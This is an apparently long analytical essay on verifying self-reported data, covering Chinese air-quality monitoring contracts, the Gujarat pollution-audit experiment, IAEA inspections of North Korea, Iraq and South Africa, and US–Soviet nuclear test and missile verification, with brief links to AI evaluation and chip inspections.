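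After a city signed its first contract with its operator, the stations reported between 3.3% and 5% less pollution, depending on the measure, while satellite estimates for the same places did not change significantly. Convenience would not explain the drop in reported pollution either. If operators had been lowering readings to win business, or raising them to force a city to buy, the readings should have changed before the contract, but Fisman and colleagues found no such change.

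The satellite comparison is the weaker part of this evidence. Satellite and ground readings of fine particles are only loosely correlated from day to day, so a real improvement of 3% to 5% might not show up clearly in satellite data. The economist Meredith Fowlie, quoted in Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022), called satellite estimates "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise". Some satellite datasets also incorporate ground readings, so they are not an independent check on them. Fisman and colleagues avoided one dataset for that reason.

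Penalties for polluters provide a separate check. After a city signed with its operator, the share of factories within 15 kilometers of a station that local regulators penalized for air pollution each quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometers away. That is a large drop, since only about 2.9% of factories had been getting such a penalty each quarter. Penalties for water pollution and noise did not change in this way. The factories closest to the stations tended to be larger and dirtier, so a city that was really cleaning up its air would be unlikely to relax enforcement against them.

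Fisman and colleagues also roughly estimated the contracts' effect on pollution. Among cities that started out more polluted, fine-particle pollution fell by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic meter less in those that had signed contracts with their operators. Earlier researchers had estimated the total benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, which would mean the contracts canceled out about 65% to 130% of it.

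The evidence for collusion is statistical, drawn from the timing of the contracts, the ages of the officials and changes in the readings. Fisman and colleagues think the exchange was probably unspoken, which would make it hard for an inspector to prove in any one city.

### Monitors that miss the bad days

American local governments also run many of the monitors that determine whether they meet federal air standards. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped working when local officials expected bad air. Counties issue public alerts for those days, so if a monitor records less often on alert days, someone may be turning it off.

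Mu and colleagues first tried this on a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey. People suspected that officials had deliberately shut it down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. They also checked more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment may also fail more often in the hot weather that brings smog, so the pattern is a reason to investigate a monitor rather than proof of what its operators intended.

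Even a monitor that works perfectly can miss the worst days if people know its schedule. Federal rules allow some American monitors to take a sample only once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days in between. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

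In Jersey City and under the six-day schedule, every published reading could have been correct, but the record was incomplete in a way that favored the party keeping it. Random sampling days would fix the problem with the schedule, but they would not stop operators from turning a monitor off. A regulator could remove much of the benefit of doing so by estimating the missing readings from neighboring monitors or satellites.

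### The Gujarat audit experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The state's High Court created the system in 1996. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to visit three times, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator.

The system had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. If a plant broke the rules, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013).

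A proper audit of a textile plant in Gujarat cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price an auditor could not afford to take all the required samples. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses and moved into consulting because they could not make a profit from accurate reports.

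Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A control group of 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.

The researchers also sent technical staff from engineering colleges and similar institutions to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. Auditors knew their readings might be back-checked, but during the first year their pay did not depend on the result. In the second year the researchers ranked them by accuracy and paid the top third 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the bottom third 35,000. An auditor who dropped from the top group to the bottom would lose 17,500 rupees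 per plant, so buying a false report became more expensive.

The researchers also needed independent readings from the control plants to measure how much auditors misreported under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors at those plants reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. Ghanem and Zhang found the same bunching in Chinese cities, but in Gujarat the researchers had a second measurement to show that the auditors' pattern was false. At the treatment plants, auditors reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so the problem was smaller but still present.

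Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group were 28.8 percentage points more likely than the back-checkers to report that a reading met the legal standard. This gap, the rate of false compliance, was 5.4 points in the treatment group, or 81% lower. Both figures are differences between two averages, so they don't identify which individual reports were false.

The researchers also measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Among plants not receiving extra government inspections, the treatment group's average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The volume of wastewater did not change, so the plants had not simply diluted their pollutants.

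The effect was clearest in water pollution. Wastewater from plants in the control group had an average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, of about 300 milligrams per liter, compared with about 150 for those in the treatment group. The overall reduction in air pollutants was small enough to be due to chance. The share of all readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Many of the worst polluters seem to have improved but remained over the limit.

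### What the experiment could not separate

Each treated plant got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The new fee, almost twice what plants had been paying, might have improved reporting by itself because it made a proper audit affordable. The back-checks might have worked just as well on auditors the plants had chosen. The bonus began only in the second year, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then auditors had a year's experience of back-checks and plants had seen what happened when a report showed high pollution.

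A separate part of the experiment tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In a wider sample of plants, the average number of inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent more than twice as many citations, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as disconnecting utilities. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the inspections had a weak effect because several steps still separated an inspection from a real penalty. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the audit reform.

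The audit reform cost little compared with its possible benefits. The researchers put the extra cost at about $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. They valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, based on what China and Colombia charged companies for the same pollutants. They call this estimate tentative because nobody had good figures for the harm these pollutants caused in Gujarat or for what the plants spent to reduce them.

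### When the checker depends on the party it checks

Even when an independent source pays the checker, the party being checked can reward it in other ways. China's ministry selected the station operators and paid their costs, much as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, but cities then rewarded the operators with other contracts. A plant in Gujarat could likewise have hired its assigned auditor as an environmental consultant, though the two-year experiment may have been too short for such arrangements to develop.

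A regulator could ban checkers from selling anything else to the organizations they check. Fisman and colleagues suggest that China's government may have avoided such a ban because it would have discouraged companies from bidding. The companies that knew how to run monitoring stations also sold monitoring equipment, and local governments were important customers. Any field with few qualified checkers has this problem. If a full ban is impractical, the regulator can at least require checkers to disclose all their business with the reporter, including contracts signed after the check. Fisman and colleagues could detect the pattern in China only because the finance ministry's database of government contracts was open to the public. In 2024 the database restricted access to the most recent three years.

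Back-checks can discourage false reports even when nobody knows how the reporter might reward the checker. In theory, a regulator could save money by back-checking very rarely and punishing very harshly. Duflo and colleagues argue against this because back-checkers can take bribes too. With fewer back-checks, a plant has fewer people to bribe and more to gain from each bribe. A regulator is therefore safer checking a moderate share of reports and having someone other than the plant pay the back-checkers.

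An organization that reports on itself can also reward a checker with access. An AI evaluator such as METR needs companies to show it private data, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to cooperate next time. In China, researchers could compare the operators' readings with satellite data that no city controlled. When the evidence is a company's private records, a second checker needs access to the same records, on terms the company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome result.

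## North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons is legally required to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. North Korea joined in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had chemically separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, far too little for a bomb. Within months, inspectors had evidence of other campaigns, but they could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

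### What states declare and how inspectors check it

A state sends the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material. Each facility then keeps accounts of what it holds, receives and sends out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check these accounts by measuring material on site, confirming the layout of buildings and keeping facilities under surveillance.

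Measuring every container on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal the containers they have already measured. If a seal is intact, the old measurement still holds. Cameras record movements between visits, for example around the pools that hold used fuel. Seals and cameras only help inspectors keep track of declared material, but cloth swipes of surfaces can pick up traces of undeclared work.

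### How many containers to check

When a store holds hundreds of containers, inspectors measure a random sample. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) gives a rule for the size of the sample:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers in the store, n is the number the inspectors check, and d is the number with false records. The inspectors are willing to accept a probability β of missing all d. The sample misses any one of the d containers with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all of them with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

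Suppose that 10 of 1,000 containers have false records and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one. Then β is 0.05, β^(1/10) is about 0.741, and the inspectors have to check about 259 containers. If only one record were false, they would have to check 950.

Inspectors don't know d, so they calculate it from the smallest theft they want to be able to detect. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors are looking for a loss of 1,500 kg. A thief could take that much by emptying 75 containers, and the inspectors would then need to check 470. The thief could instead take a fifth of the uranium from each of 375 containers, which a rough measurement might miss. But with that many false records, the inspectors would need only 96 precise measurements. They can guard against both methods by checking many containers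 roughly and fewer precisely.

Spreading the theft over several stores does not help the thief either. The inspectors are more likely to miss the smaller theft in each store, but the thief has to get away with all of them, and the overall chance of escape stays at about 5%.

A sample of declared containers, however large, cannot include an undeclared one. In North Korea, inspectors could have measured every gram of the declared plutonium and still not known whether there was more. To find out, they needed evidence of what workers had done in the past.

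### Dating the plutonium

North Korea had separated the plutonium at its main nuclear center, Yongbyon, in an unfinished plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that inspectors took swipe samples from inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium.

Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium has almost none, and the amount then builds up at a known rate. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is:

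ratio = 2^(t/14) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. (Americium-241 also decays, but too slowly to make much difference.) If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the samples from mid-1992 should have had a ratio slightly above 10%. According to Albright, the IAEA's analyses pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

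The dates are stronger evidence that there was more than one campaign than that there were exactly three. If workers fail to remove all the americium, the plutonium will look older than it is, which could produce a false date of 1989. Leftover americium cannot make plutonium look younger, so it would not explain the date of 1991. A sample that mixes plutonium from 1989 and 1991 can also look as if it came from 1990. The ratio of americium to plutonium does not depend on the size of the sample, so it cannot be used to work out how much plutonium each campaign produced.

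North Korea had voluntarily let the inspectors take these swipes. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former IAEA staff recall that the North Koreans did not know how much a swipe could reveal. The IAEA had only recently gained access to the technique, through its work in Iraq. A government that knew about it could have cleaned or replaced the glove boxes before the inspectors arrived, so the next country to hide plutonium was unlikely to make the same mistake.

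### Waste from a different batch of fuel

The inspectors also compared the separated plutonium with the waste left from separating it. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. In Albright's figures for this type of reactor, the share is about 2.25% to 2.5% in lightly used fuel and 4.3% in fuel that has produced about twice as much energy. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel rods should therefore have the same plutonium-240 share, but North Korea's did not.

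Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the United Nations Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". According to the text of his briefing (IAEA, 1993), there should therefore be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. The samples also indicated that the fuel had been in use for longer than North Korea had declared, so it would have contained more plutonium.

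North Korea replied that the waste had become mixed with older waste from a 1975 experiment, in which its scientists separated a few grams of plutonium from a research reactor's fuel. It also argued that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the newer reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies. Neither explanation could account for the glove-box measurements, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its claims.

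The inspectors could not tell from any of this how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. It could have been at most a few tens of grams if it came from the research reactor, but several kilograms if it came from the newer reactor.

Albright based the larger estimate on information from American officials, who said the newer reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. That was long enough to unload between half and all of its fuel, or 25 to 50 tonnes. Judging by the IAEA's samples, each tonne would have contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium, for a total of about 7 to 14 kg. After losses in processing, this might have been enough for one or two bombs. But the estimate assumes that North Korea used the shutdown to unload fuel, which nobody outside the country had seen it do. Albright warns that such estimates may be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated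 North Korea's plutonium.

### Two hidden waste sites

The missing waste was worth looking for because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, Blix told the Security Council, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, separating 10 kg would have left about 2,000 cubic meters.

In the fall of 1992, the IAEA received American satellite photographs of two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory that inspectors had visited in September, when they saw a single story with military equipment inside. Older photographs showed two stories and trenches running from the laboratory to the building. Workers had later piled earth around the lower story. The second site looked like a Soviet-designed waste store that the IAEA knew from Iraq. North Korea had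 covered it with earth and planted trees on it.

North Korea refused to let the inspectors return to the building or visit the second site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA answered that a state cannot exempt a site from inspection by calling it military, and offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets.

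The objection to outside intelligence was partly reasonable, because the photographs came from the United States, which was hostile to North Korea and could choose which ones to share. But the IAEA had found the discrepancies in its own samples in July, before it saw the photographs. It used the photographs to decide where to look next, and samples from the two sites could have shown the suspicion was wrong.

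On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a "special inspection", which the standard agreement allows when a state's information is inadequate. The IAEA had never used this power to demand access to an undeclared site. Its governing board backed the request on February 25. On March 12 North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, and on April 1 the board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

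### Detection without compliance

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, shortly before it would have taken effect, but did not open the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it prepared to unload the newer reactor, which gave the inspectors another way to check the reactor's history. If the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea maintained, the country could not have removed most of the reactor's fuel in 1989. To check this, the IAEA wanted to take a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 fuel rods from chosen positions and measure how long they had been in use.

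North Korea offered to let the inspectors choose rods later, from the storage pool. The IAEA refused because nobody would then know where in the reactor each rod had been. Rods near the center receive several times as much irradiation as those at the edge, so a rod's measurement means little unless its position is known. North Korea had said that unloading would take two months, but it brought in a second machine and removed nearly all the fuel in less than one. By June 2 the IAEA could no longer select the rods it needed.

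The penalties were weak. The IAEA's board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency, although the NPT still required it to accept inspections. The United States sought sanctions at the Security Council, but China and Japan opposed them. After former US president Jimmy Carter visited the country in June, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program and let inspectors monitor the freeze, but it did not agree to an investigation of its past production.

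The freeze lasted until December 2002, when North Korea announced that it would expel the last two inspectors, according to Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. The following month, it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* describes a nuclear test in February 2013 that was slightly larger than the earlier ones. In September 2022, the IAEA reported that it had not had access to any site in the country since April 2009, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

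The inspectors had shown that the 1992 declaration was false or incomplete, but they never established how much plutonium it left out. The freeze kept the fuel unloaded in 1994 under observation for eight years, but North Korea accepted the freeze in talks with the United States, after the finding of a breach had failed to make it open the two sites.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, Iraq's declared nuclear sites passed inspection while a secret weapons program went on elsewhere. Former inspectors say in the PNNL interviews that they could see little of Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. They had access to four locations there, and an earth bank at least 30 meters high surrounded the center. Inspections took place in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in between.

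After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, at any time, and to interview anyone. At Tarmiya, inspectors photographed halls that an American expert recognized as a plant for enriching uranium with giant magnets. Iraq had described Tarmiya as an ordinary industrial site, but it admitted what the plant was for after swipe samples from the site picked up traces of nuclear material.

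Former inspectors disagree with the common view that the IAEA failed in Iraq. One argues that inspectors concentrated on declared material because governments had assumed that NPT signatories would comply with the treaty. The inspector concedes that the IAEA could have noticed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, because Iraq was seeking parts abroad and had left traces in public sources. But the magnet program used almost entirely Iraqi equipment, and apparently nobody outside the country knew about it.

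Governments strengthened inspections because Iraq had nearly succeeded, and the disputes over North Korea and South Africa also influenced the new rules. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, states also declare certain sites that hold no nuclear material, such as buildings next to nuclear facilities. Baker notes that inspectors can investigate a suspicious site with much less political difficulty than under the older agreements. But the protocol is voluntary and gives inspectors far less freedom than they had in Iraq. The IAEA also points out that, under the older system, some states with very little nuclear material have agreements that do not even require an initial report.

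Baker, who uses this history to consider inspections of AI chips, finds no known major failures where the Additional Protocol applies. That is encouraging, but the known failures would not include a secret program that was never detected. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, and those with something to hide have more reason to refuse.

### South Africa's old records

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. To judge whether the declaration was complete, the IAEA had to work out how much the country's enrichment plant had produced since the 1970s.

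The obvious check was to compare the uranium that went into the plant with what came out. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, leaving behind a large amount of depleted uranium. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the amounts of uranium-235 going in and coming out did not match. The plant's managers had not measured the depleted uranium carefully because they thought it had little value. A small percentage error in measuring such a large quantity could hide a significant amount of bomb material.

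The inspectors therefore estimated production from the plant's operating records. South Africa was required to keep records for only five years, but it had kept about 15 years' worth and shared them with the inspectors. The records covered which parts of the plant were running, what went in and out, and, from 1980 onward, how much electricity the plant used. Rich Hooper, who worked on the estimate, says in the PNNL interviews that he reached his figure for possible production before he knew what South Africa had declared, so the declaration could not influence it.

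The records could have been forged, so the inspectors sampled the paper and ink, and laboratories in several countries confirmed their age. The records also agreed with one another. A forger would have had to invent 15 years of detailed entries consistent with the plant's transfers, equipment and power use. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount. By then, further work on the records had greatly reduced the discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance.

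During the first part of this investigation, South Africa was still hiding that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its president announced this in March 1993. Workers had finished removing and melting down the uranium on September 6, 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect. The declaration of material that inspectors had confirmed appears to have been complete, but it did not cover what the material had been used for.

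The inspectors had even visited the site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa planned to test a bomb and had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. In 1992 they saw a metal building there, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. That finding may well have been correct, since a shaft never used for an explosion leaves no radioactive traces, but the inspectors learned what the site was for only when South Africa told them.

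## Nuclear test yields and missile counts in US–Soviet treaties

Measurements exposed a false declaration by North Korea, but in the 1980s, measurements of Soviet nuclear tests led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of violating a treaty it was probably obeying.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons. Neither country had ratified the treaty by the late 1980s, but both said they were complying with it. The Soviet Union announced the yields of only a few tests, so American scientists estimated the rest from the seismic waves that the explosions sent through the earth.

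### Soviet explosions and Nevada rock

The main measure was the magnitude mb, which seismologists calculate from P waves, the compression waves that travel deep through the earth. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. To convert a magnitude into a yield, scientists need past explosions of known yield, and the American ones were mostly in Nevada.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains why this caused trouble. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a bomb there produces larger P waves at distant stations than the same bomb would in Nevada.

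Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site:

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or a yield of about 467 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the treaty limit.

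The US government did not make the whole of this mistake. From 1977 it subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes to allow for the difference in rock. With these formulas, that brings the 467 kilotons down to 264, which is still far over the limit. Getting to 150 takes a correction of 0.40. Small differences in the correction matter a lot because each tenth of a magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. (The government's own formulas were classified, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem.)

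### Accusations of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The suspicion arose because several Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and because the highest Soviet magnitudes had risen from 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to 6.2 in later years.

Many seismologists thought the correction was wrong. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that internal Defense Department studies had shown the difference between the sites in the early 1970s. By its account, the government rejected those studies until 1977 and then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence then pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. Evernden had done some of the early research, so this is one side's account of the dispute. But the Office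 of Technology Assessment also reports that government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and that the government raised it several times.

The best evidence for a larger correction came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock at either site. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (Sykes and Cifuentes, 1984) used them to estimate Soviet yields and confirmed a large bias in the P-wave method. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two methods agree for Semipalatinsk, and a separate method based on P-wave travel times also gave 0.45.

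Another check on the correction used intelligence estimates instead of more seismology. American intelligence had estimated that the warheads on new Soviet missiles of the 1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have tested little in that range before 1976, but to have conducted five tests at 600 to 800 kilotons, a size for which it had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, those five tests come out at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the estimated range. The check assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield.

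Even with the larger correction of 0.45, estimates for the largest Semipalatinsk tests since 1978 were 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175, which was above the treaty limit of 150. Evernden and Marsh saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150, and expected the seismology to explain the difference. That is plausible, since a correction of 0.50 would lower the average to about 150. But a correction chosen because it makes the tests appear to comply can't be used to check compliance. Settling the question required measuring a Soviet explosion of known yield.

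### Random error and calibration error

Even if a country obeyed the 150-kiloton limit, some estimates of its test yields would probably exceed it. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half of the estimates will be above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods give estimates above the limit for about as many American tests.

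Random error in yield estimates gives little protection to a country that cheats. American officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the time the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. At that accuracy, a single 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of being estimated below 150 kilotons. If the errors are independent, the chance that five such tests are all estimated below 150 kilotons is about 0.04%.

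An error in calibration shifts every reading in the same direction, so collecting more readings does not correct it. A checker's instrument therefore has to be calibrated on the system it measures. The Nevada formula was quite accurate in Nevada but failed in Kazakhstan because nobody had calibrated it there.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Once in force, the treaty would require each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area for calibration. However, the Senate had withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, which delayed the release of data that might have resolved those doubts. The yields each country handed over would also have been self-reported, and the treaty gave neither country a way to verify them.

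An American method called CORRTEX provided an independent measurement of yield. Technicians drilled a second hole beside the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. Scientists could then calculate the yield to within a factor of about 1.3 from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

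The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons, which required foreign staff and equipment at the test site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a few calibration tests would be enough. After those tests, distant seismic stations could also measure Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.3, and the visits could stop.

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva and agreed to settle the matter by experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each government would explode a bomb at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the explosion there. A White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988) announced the first test, in Nevada on August 17, 1988. The second followed near Semipalatinsk in September. The treaty took effect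 in 1990, 16 years after the two countries signed it.

Better calibration could only come from the Soviet test site itself, so the accused country had to cooperate to clear its name.

### Counting missiles

Missiles are easier to measure than explosions, but they can move. The first agreements limiting them, in the 1970s, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

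Under the INF Treaty and START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, each country could station about 30 monitors outside certain missile factories in the other country. According to Baker, the monitors watched the fence and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a restricted missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. Negotiators dropped this monitoring from the next major treaty, New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

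New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two countries exchanged lists of the number, types and locations of their missiles and bombers, and notified each other of changes. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identification number that inspectors could check against the lists. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its main factory. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this gave the United States a chance to watch by satellite. The treaty barred each country from interfering with the other's satellite monitoring, for example by jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles.

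According to the US State Department, the quota was 18 inspections a year, with ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The inspecting country picked the site and gave short notice, so the host had little time to move anything. Inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile, though the host put soft covers over them to hide their design.

START I allowed 28 inspections a year and New START only 18, a drop that worried critics. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answers that New START covered only 35 sites, all in Russia, while START I covered 70 across Russia and three other former Soviet republics. It quotes Admiral Mullen, then America's top military officer, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per site as before. That figure counts each visit to a base with deployed weapons as two, because inspectors could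 now do in one visit what had previously taken two. If each visit is counted once, the rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site per year, an increase of just under 30%.

### What a site-by-site list adds

Baker points out that a detailed lie is easier to disprove, so a list is useful even from a suspected cheat. If Russia declares a number for each base, one visit to one base can be enough to show that the declaration is false, whereas the United States would have to know about many Russian bases to disprove a total.

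Suppose a treaty allows 700 missiles, and a country declares 700 but secretly keeps 50 more. If it had to declare only a total, a photograph of one of the extra missiles would prove nothing, because the country could say it was one of the 700. The checker would have to find more than 700 missiles and show that none had been counted twice. If the country had to list every missile by site and identifier, a single unlisted missile would be a violation. The list therefore makes it useful to visit a small sample of sites, as it did with containers of nuclear material.

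Inspectors under New START could visit only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find missiles anywhere else. Satellites may spot a missile where there should not be one, though they cannot read its serial number. A country could perhaps keep a few missiles hidden in a warehouse for years, but it would have trouble training crews on them or moving them to a working base without risking an inspection. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, similarly argued to the Senate that inspections would deter cheating because each side would know the other could find discrepancies, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

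### Baker's judgment of the track record

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking compliance with missile limits and nuclear test bans. An international network designed to have about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, which North Korea also announced.

The record on missile counts is harder to interpret. Neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed, so Baker calls these verification systems "untested" against the most serious violation. Verification may have deterred cheating, or neither country may have wanted many more missiles than the treaties allowed.

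Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but the timing of the accusation leaves this uncertain. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the case is better evidence about satellites and other intelligence than about visits to missile bases.

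Baker also gives reasons to think that few secret nuclear weapons programs have stayed secret. Governments often want others to know about their weapons, since an unknown weapon deters nobody, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Deterrence is a weaker reason to disclose missiles above a treaty limit, because a country with hundreds of declared missiles gains little by revealing illegal ones.

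### The end of New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to its limits. The United States could then check that promise only with satellites and other intelligence.

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a shared limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Keeping the limits would not in itself have brought back the inspections.

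The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November, without a major breakthrough. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two countries have more than 5,000 each. China has never exchanged missile lists or inspections under a treaty like New START. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

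## Benchmark scores, proofs and withheld findings from AI companies

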